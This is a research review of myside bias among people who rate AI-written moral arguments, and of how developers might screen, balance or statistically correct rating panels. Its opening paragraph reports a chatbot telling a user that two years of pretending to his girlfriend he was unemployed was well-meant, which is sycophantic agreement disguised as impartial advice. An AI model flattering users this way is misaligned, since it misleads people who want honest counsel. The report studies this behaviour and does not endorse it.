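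A chatbot's careful wording probably helps hide that it is agreeing with the user. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives an example from this research. A user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model replied that his actions were unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. A reader who wants to be in the right can easily mistake this for impartial advice.

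These results and the fairness ratings in the approval study suggest that raters can't remove the lean by marking down text that looks biased to them, because they would tend to mark down text that disagrees with them.

### AI-written moral arguments and advice

Few studies have recorded people's own positions before asking them to rate AI-written moral arguments. Most research on AI and moral questions compares sources or measures whether people change their minds.

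*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The 187 participants, including lay people, business students, scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful, and 57 per cent preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated the quality of moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. These comparisons cannot show whether people like AI moral writing more when it agrees with them.

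*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) found that people agreed more with AI than human justifications in personal moral dilemmas, but agreed less with any justification they believed an AI had written.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) comes closer because it took participants' own agreement into account. In four studies with 2,604 participants, people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, and trusted both kinds less when their advice was utilitarian, such as sacrificing one person to save several. Even people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. The studies measured trust in the adviser, not the quality of its argument. The distrust of utilitarian advice fits the complaint about cost-benefit analysis in the approval study.

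*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, where they can sacrifice one person to save five, and then read an AI argument against their own answer. Thirty-two per cent reversed their judgment in the version where they divert a trolley, and 37 per cent did in the version where they push a man off a footbridge. These reversals suggest that myside bias doesn't make people immovable on these questions, but few people have convictions about them.

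People may also change their minds without being persuaded by the reasoning. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Good reasons made the AI's recommendation no more persuasive than no reasons, while absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Raters like these might reject an absurd argument without rating a good one above a bare assertion.

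Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions about values without holding a real view. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. So a myside score means little for a rater whose position changes each time they are asked.

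The approval study remains the closest to a direct test of myside bias in ratings of AI-written moral text, since it recorded participants' positions on issues such as abortion and included answers for each side. But participants rated their approval of the answers instead of the strength of the arguments, and nobody rated both sides of the same issue. The study therefore measures the average bias of a group but not the bias of each individual.

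### Ability, open-mindedness and the missing answer key

None of these studies tested whether raters with higher cognitive ability or higher scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) favour their own side less when they rate AI text. DiGiuseppe and Robison checked whether the warning about ChatGPT worked differently on strong partisans, people who distrusted the other party, people who trusted AI, and people who said they knew the topic well, and found no significant differences. However, self-rated knowledge is a weak proxy for ability, and the test was about how people respond to a warning, not how they rate arguments.

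*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) included a measure closer to a thinking disposition. In the first experiment, Republicans rated opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal broadcaster, in their original form or after an AI had toned down the emotive words. This made no difference to their ratings. In the second, the AI changed how the headlines framed the issue. Conservatives found the new versions more trustworthy and more complete, and liberals did not object.

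Feroz and Kunst examined whether cognitive flexibility, the capacity to revise one's beliefs in response to new information, changed the effect of rewriting headlines. Their design can show whether flexible people respond more to a rewritten headline, but not whether they are less biased. Testing that would require comparing people's ratings of equally good headlines for each side.

The best guess is that the weak link between cognitive ability and myside bias also holds for AI-written text, but this is an inference from studies of human-written arguments. AI text might differ, for instance if its fluency makes weak arguments harder for everyone to spot.

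Applying findings from political and factual tasks to moral ones requires a further inference. Rahman and colleagues could count a change of mind as an improvement because scientific evidence settled whether each claim was true, and DiGiuseppe and Robison could rely on broad agreement among economists. No comparable standard exists for whether abortion is wrong. Researchers can still measure how much raters favour their own side on a moral issue, as the approval study did. But when a rater gives up an opinion after reading an AI argument, researchers can't tell from the outcome alone whether the rater corrected a mistake or was talked out of a sound view.

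## What this implies for choosing and correcting panels of raters

Developers who want people to judge AI-written moral arguments can choose who sits on the panel, change what the raters do, or correct the ratings afterwards. The value of these steps depends on how evenly the panel divides on the issue.

Suppose a panel rates two equally good arguments, one for each side, and every rater gives the argument for their own side g points more than the other. If a share p of the raters is on the first side, the argument for that side will come out ahead on average by

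p·g − (1 − p)·g = g(2p − 1)

With a gap of 2 points, the panel leans by 0.8 points if it splits 70 to 30, by 1.4 points if it splits 85 to 15, and not at all if it splits evenly. Recruiting more people in the same way doesn't reduce the lean. A panel of 10,000 raters who split 70 to 30 will still lean by 0.8 points, with less noise. On an 85 to 15 panel, an argument for the minority's side has to be more than 1.4 points better than its rival to get the higher average.

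### Screening for ability or open-mindedness

Screening raters for cognitive ability or actively open-minded thinking (AOT) should make a panel more sensitive to argument quality, since people who score high on either tend to follow experts' ratings more closely. This prevents some mistakes. Suppose the 85 to 15 panel compares a strong argument for the minority's side with a weak one for the majority's. If its members rate strong arguments only 1 point above weak ones, as Rater B did, the weak argument wins by 0.4 points. If they rate strong arguments 4 points higher, as Rater A did, the strong argument wins by 2.6 points.

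When the arguments are equally good, both panels lean by the same 1.4 points. The evidence gives no good reason to expect screened raters to have a smaller myside gap. The Finnish study of fallacies did find a smaller gap among people who were good at scientific reasoning, but that may be a floor effect of its rating scale.

Screening raters for AOT can also make a panel lean toward certain opinions. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, report a correlation of .36 between AOT and liberal ideology. The link was stronger for social than for economic liberalism, which matters for a panel that judges arguments about abortion or euthanasia. Religious people tend to score lower. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, gave a short AOT questionnaire to 1,692 people in three studies. High scorers tended to be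 more liberal, reject traditional moral values and doubt religious claims, and the scores also predicted opinions about abortion.

If a population has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlates at .36 with liberal ideology, a developer who hires only from the top half on AOT will get a panel that is about 62 per cent liberal. On an issue that divides people by ideology, if raters score arguments for their own side 2 points higher than arguments for the other side, the panel's ratings will lean liberal by about 0.5 points, whereas a balanced panel's would not lean either way. Hiring only from the top tenth makes the panel about 75 per cent liberal and the lean about 1 point. The effect would be smaller on an issue such as the death penalty, where opinions follow ideology less closely.

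The choice of AOT questionnaire also affects who gets onto a panel. In their 2023 review, Stanovich and Toplak trace some very strong negative correlations between AOT and religiosity, around −.6, to questionnaires of seven or eight items, at least half of which asked about changing one's "beliefs" instead of "opinions". They put the true correlation at −.20 to −.30. If a panel took only people who scored in the top half on AOT, about 42 of every 100 would come from the more religious half of the population with a correlation of −.25, and about 30 with a correlation of −.6.

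AOT measures more than liberalism. In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, high scorers were less authoritarian on both right-wing and left-wing measures. They were also less likely to believe that Donald Trump's campaign had staged the 2024 attempt on his life, although liberals found that claim more believable than conservatives did. A developer may therefore have good reason to want high scorers, and can select them without changing the balance between the two sides of an issue by screening each side separately. For example, the developer could choose the top-scoring half of the people who support the death penalty and the top-scoring half of those who oppose it. The pass mark would then usually be lower for one side than for the other.

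### Screening for agreement

In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets of arguments with quality ratings. For 18 of them, researchers selected raters for their consistency with experts, and for three they excluded raters who were inconsistent with the other raters. Romberg and colleagues object that excluding these raters treats diversity as error.

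Dropping raters who often disagree with their colleagues can remove one side of a divided moral issue from the panel altogether. Suppose a panel split 85 to 15 on the issue chooses between pairs of equally good opposing arguments, and each rater picks their own side's argument 70 per cent of the time. A rater in the majority will agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 56 per cent of the time, and a rater in the minority about 44 per cent. Given enough comparisons, a rule that dropped everyone who agreed with colleagues less than half the time would drop the whole minority.

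Agreement with experts is a better standard, but experts don't agree much with each other either. Romberg and colleagues analysed a set of online debate arguments rated by students, paid online workers and the experts who had devised the rating scheme. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on overall quality was .44 among the experts, .23 among the students and .14 among the online workers.

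Romberg and colleagues then imagined a model that had perfectly learned the experts' average ratings. On a scale from 1 to 3, its predictions would differ from the students' averages by 0.69 points and from the online workers' averages by 0.43. Some of these gaps is noise from having few raters, but the choice of raters evidently makes a large difference even before anyone considers which side they are on.

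### Asking raters how biased they are

Research on the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see less bias in themselves than in others, suggests that biased raters can't identify themselves. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,057 participants. In the first, participants read descriptions of 14 biases and rated from 1 to 7 how much they and the average survey respondent showed each one. For confirmation bias, their mean rating was 4.16 for themselves and 4.80 for the average respondent. They also rated themselves lower on the other 13 biases.

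The second experiment also measured how biased participants actually were on six tasks. If people who saw themselves as less biased than others were right, those with larger blind spots should have shown less bias. This was true on only one task, which tested the halo effect (letting a general impression of someone affect judgments of their particular qualities). None of the tasks measured myside bias in rating arguments, but one measured belief bias, which is fairly similar.

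People with higher cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of .20 in both experiments), and so did people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (.16 and .19). In the second experiment, people with higher ability showed less bias on three tasks, but this didn't account for their larger blind spots. Ability gives little or no protection against myside bias, so a panel of able, open-minded raters might be a little more confident of its impartiality than other panels without being more impartial.

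Mandel and colleagues offer a less damning explanation of the blind spot. The descriptions tell participants that people show these biases, so someone who rates the average respondent as biased may be accepting what the researcher said. The descriptions don't imply anything about the participant in particular. Consistent with this, 74 per cent of participants in the first experiment gave others an average rating above the middle of the scale, compared with 50 per cent for themselves. This explanation weakens the claim that people are deluded about themselves, but it doesn't make their answers any more useful for finding biased raters.

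AOT questionnaires have the same limitation. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that researchers who want to know how someone treats contrary evidence on an issue have to show them some and see how they respond. A developer could do this by having each rater judge matched arguments on both sides. But myside scores are noisy and vary from issue to issue, so dropping raters with high scores is unlikely to work well unless each rater has judged many pairs on the issue in question.

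### Recording opinions and balancing the panel

A developer can remove a panel's lean by finding out which side each rater is on and recruiting equal numbers from both, without measuring how biased each rater is. Few researchers have recorded which side their raters are on. Romberg and colleagues found 85 datasets with ratings made at least partly by hand. Five of them include raters' positions on the issues, three include their political views, and 45 give no information about the raters.

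Stray and colleagues, who did record positions, also set quotas of 45 per cent conservatives, 15 per cent moderates and 40 per cent liberals, because their pilot studies had attracted too many liberals. The liberal and moderate places filled within days, but the researchers had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. Developers who recruit whoever is available online can expect a similar skew, at least in the United States.

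Quotas by ideology do not guarantee balance on every issue, since many people hold a mixture of liberal and conservative positions. The same rater might be in the minority on euthanasia and the majority on the death penalty. A developer with a large pool of raters could first ask everyone about every issue, then assign them so that each issue gets equal numbers from both sides. The developer should also ask how strongly raters hold their views, because this is the best-supported predictor of myside bias.

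Age, sex and ethnicity are poor substitutes for these questions. Stray and colleagues found that such characteristics had almost no effect on ratings once they took each participant's side into account. But they tested only whether some groups gave higher ratings overall. If older participants preferred conservative answers and disliked liberal ones, the two effects could cancel out. The result does not prove that demographic balance is useless, but there is little reason to rely on it when one question about the issue would be enough.

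### Correcting the ratings

If a panel is already lopsided, a developer can average the ratings within each side and then average the two results. This removes the lean if both sides have the same myside gap, but it makes the ratings less precise because the few raters on the smaller side determine half the result. If ratings vary equally within each side, a panel of n raters with a share p on one side becomes as precise as an evenly split panel of 4np(1 − p) raters.

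| Split in a panel of 100 | Weight of each minority rater relative to a majority rater | Equivalent number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1 | 100 |
| 70 to 30 | 2.3 | 84 |
| 85 to 15 | 5.7 | 51 |
| 95 to 5 | 19 | 19 |

Weighting is still better than discarding majority raters until the sides are equal, which would leave only 30 people on the 85 to 15 panel. But weighting relies on the 15 minority raters to represent everyone on their side. If they are unrepresentative, perhaps because few people with their views work as raters, weighting magnifies the ways they differ from the rest of their side.

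Developers can recover some of the lost precision by having every rater judge several pairs of opposing arguments and including opinion as a term in a statistical model:

D_ij = Q_j + g·s_i + e_ij

D_ij is how much higher rater i rates the first side's argument than the second side's in pair j. Q_j is how much better the first side's argument really is, and s_i is 1 for raters on the first side and −1 for raters on the second. With one pair, the model gives the same estimate and precision as weighting the two sides equally, equivalent to 51 raters. With 20 pairs on the same issue, all of them help to estimate the gap g, and the 85 to 15 panel becomes equivalent to about 95 raters if everyone has the same gap on every pair. The real gain is smaller because some people are more biased than others, and adding pairs does not add to the 15 minority raters.

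Researchers have used models of this kind, though not to correct ratings of moral arguments. In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020), eight people labelled each sentence according to whether it presented global warming as a serious concern. The researchers suspected that sceptics would be quicker to see a sentence as exaggerating the threat, so they estimated each labeller's bias, partly from information about the labeller, along with the character of each sentence. Using that information helps when someone has labelled only 30 to 50 sentences, because the estimate can draw on labels from similar people. Stray and colleagues included participants' sides in a regression to explain approval of AI answers about policy.

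None of these corrections shows which argument is right, or even which is better. Suppose supporters of abortion rights rate an argument for their side 3 points above an argument against it, while opponents rate the argument against 1 point higher. Weighting the two groups equally gives the argument for abortion rights a lead of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point. If myside bias adds 2 points to each group's preference for its own side, that lead reflects quality. But the arguments could also be equally good, with bias adding 3 points among supporters and 1 among opponents. The ratings are identical in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them alone which is true.

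In Stray and colleagues' study, the two sides had equal gaps on average over 20 issues, but on a particular issue the more committed side may well have the larger gap. Neutral raters could provide a check, since people without a view tend not to show the bias. On a heated issue, though, they may be hard to find or have given the issue little thought.

### Comparing arguments on the same side

Some tasks avoid myside bias by never asking raters to compare the two sides. *Differential Bias* (2022) describes earlier work by Habernal and Gurevych, who gave people two arguments with the same stance on an issue and asked which was more convincing. Researchers can calculate a ranking from many such choices. A supporter of the death penalty may add 2 points to every argument for it, but this cancels out when both arguments are for it.

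Having raters compare only arguments for the same position seems the most promising way to judge how well an AI system argues. A developer could have a model write several arguments for abolishing the death penalty and several for keeping it, then have raters choose the best in each set. Raters would reward good arguments on both sides, and even a very lopsided panel could not favour one side over the other.

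The cancellation is imperfect, because people have opinions about reasons as well as conclusions. Someone who opposes abortion on religious grounds may prefer a weak religious argument against it to a strong secular one. Raters from the other side might not share that preference, so having both sides judge each set is worthwhile. A developer also can't use same-side comparisons to learn whether the best argument for abolition is better than the best argument against it.

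Habernal and Gurevych collected about 16,000 comparisons of arguments from online debates, and their data include raters' own positions. Researchers could therefore check how well opinions cancel out in practice.

### Changing the questions and instructions

Asking raters separately whether they agree with a conclusion and whether the reasons support it would, in principle, distinguish the two judgments. Narrow questions about support have reduced the influence of opinion on ratings of single-sentence arguments but not removed it. Rewording the question seems to help less with longer AI answers, since Stray and colleagues' participants rated fairness much as they rated approval. Earlier research on news also found that ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness are correlated.

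Asking raters about fairness may add its own bias, since people with strong views often see even-handed news coverage as slanted against them. More specific questions, such as whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, should work better than synonyms for "good", but this still needs testing on AI-written moral arguments.

Telling raters to ignore their opinions is easy, but in experiments it has usually had little effect unless the instruction also told people how to check their judgment. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), ten raters per argument were asked whether, regardless of their own opinion, they would recommend it to a friend for a speech on the topic. The researchers chose 600 people who had been reliable in earlier tasks and removed anyone who failed more than a fifth of the hidden test questions. Raters agreed well about which side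 an argument was on (.83 out of 1) but hardly at all about whether it was good (.12). Everyone received the same instruction, so the study can't show whether it helped. But the low agreement suggests that careful selection and a clear question do not necessarily produce a shared standard of quality.

Having opposed raters discuss the arguments has worked well for logic puzzles, and listening to two AI debaters helped people judge claims about COVID-19. In both cases, the researchers could check the answers. Stray and colleagues point to recent evidence that political motives can help crowdsourced fact-checking, presumably because people look hard for errors in claims they dislike. Opposed raters could do the same for moral arguments by pointing out false premises and missing steps.

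A developer who tries this should collect ratings both before and after the discussion. People who have talked to each other no longer give independent ratings, and one side may give way for social reasons without being convinced. Group composition also matters, because a lone dissenter among six people who agree is in a weak position. A panel split 85 to 15 can supply only 15 opposed pairs.

### Objections to balancing

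Giving both sides equal weight is a value judgment, because it treats them as equally credible. If a developer in the 1850s had recruited equal numbers of abolitionists and defenders of slavery, this would have removed the panel's lean but given the defenders half the influence over its ratings. Stray and colleagues discuss a related criticism, that treating unequal groups equally can preserve injustice. They reply that equal weight gives more influence to small groups, which often have less power, and that people disagree about which side has the power. They also accept that some positions, such as incitement to violence, should not be represented.

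Leaving the ratings unweighted is also a choice, since it lets whoever signed up determine the balance. Weighting the sides by their share of the population is more principled, but the 1.4-point lean returns if the public is split 85 to 15. That may be acceptable if the panel is meant to decide what a model should say, but an argument shouldn't get extra points for quality because its side is popular. A developer who thinks one side is wrong could give it less weight, but would be deciding the moral question before the raters had seen any arguments.

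Someone also has to decide which views count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation. If there is room for k positions in a population of n people, any group of at least n/k people with similar views should have a position that represents them. With four positions and 1,000 people, a like-minded group of 250 would qualify. The rule depends only on how many people hold a view, so a popular position gets in even if the evidence for it is weak, and a well-supported one may be left out if few people hold it.

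Another objection is that correction throws away information. Romberg and colleagues argue that arguments often have several valid assessments, so researchers should publish each person's ratings and not only an average. Just 24 of the 103 datasets include individual ratings. On a moral issue, disagreement may show that the sides start from different premises. Some of it will also come from carelessness or unclear arguments, and Romberg and colleagues note that methods for separating these sources of disagreement are only beginning to appear.

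Even without such methods, a developer can report each side's average separately. Suppose one argument gets 8 from supporters and 4 from opponents, while another gets 6 from both. Both arguments average 6 when the sides are weighted equally, but the first appeals to people who already agree with it, while the second is moderately acceptable to both sides.

Stray and colleagues' method would choose the second. They discard any answer if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest difference between the sides. In their study, the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues and neither one-sided answer won on any. The method suits a developer deciding what a model should say when a user asks about abortion. It is much less suitable for finding the best argument against abortion, since an argument that both sides like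 equally may hardly take a position.
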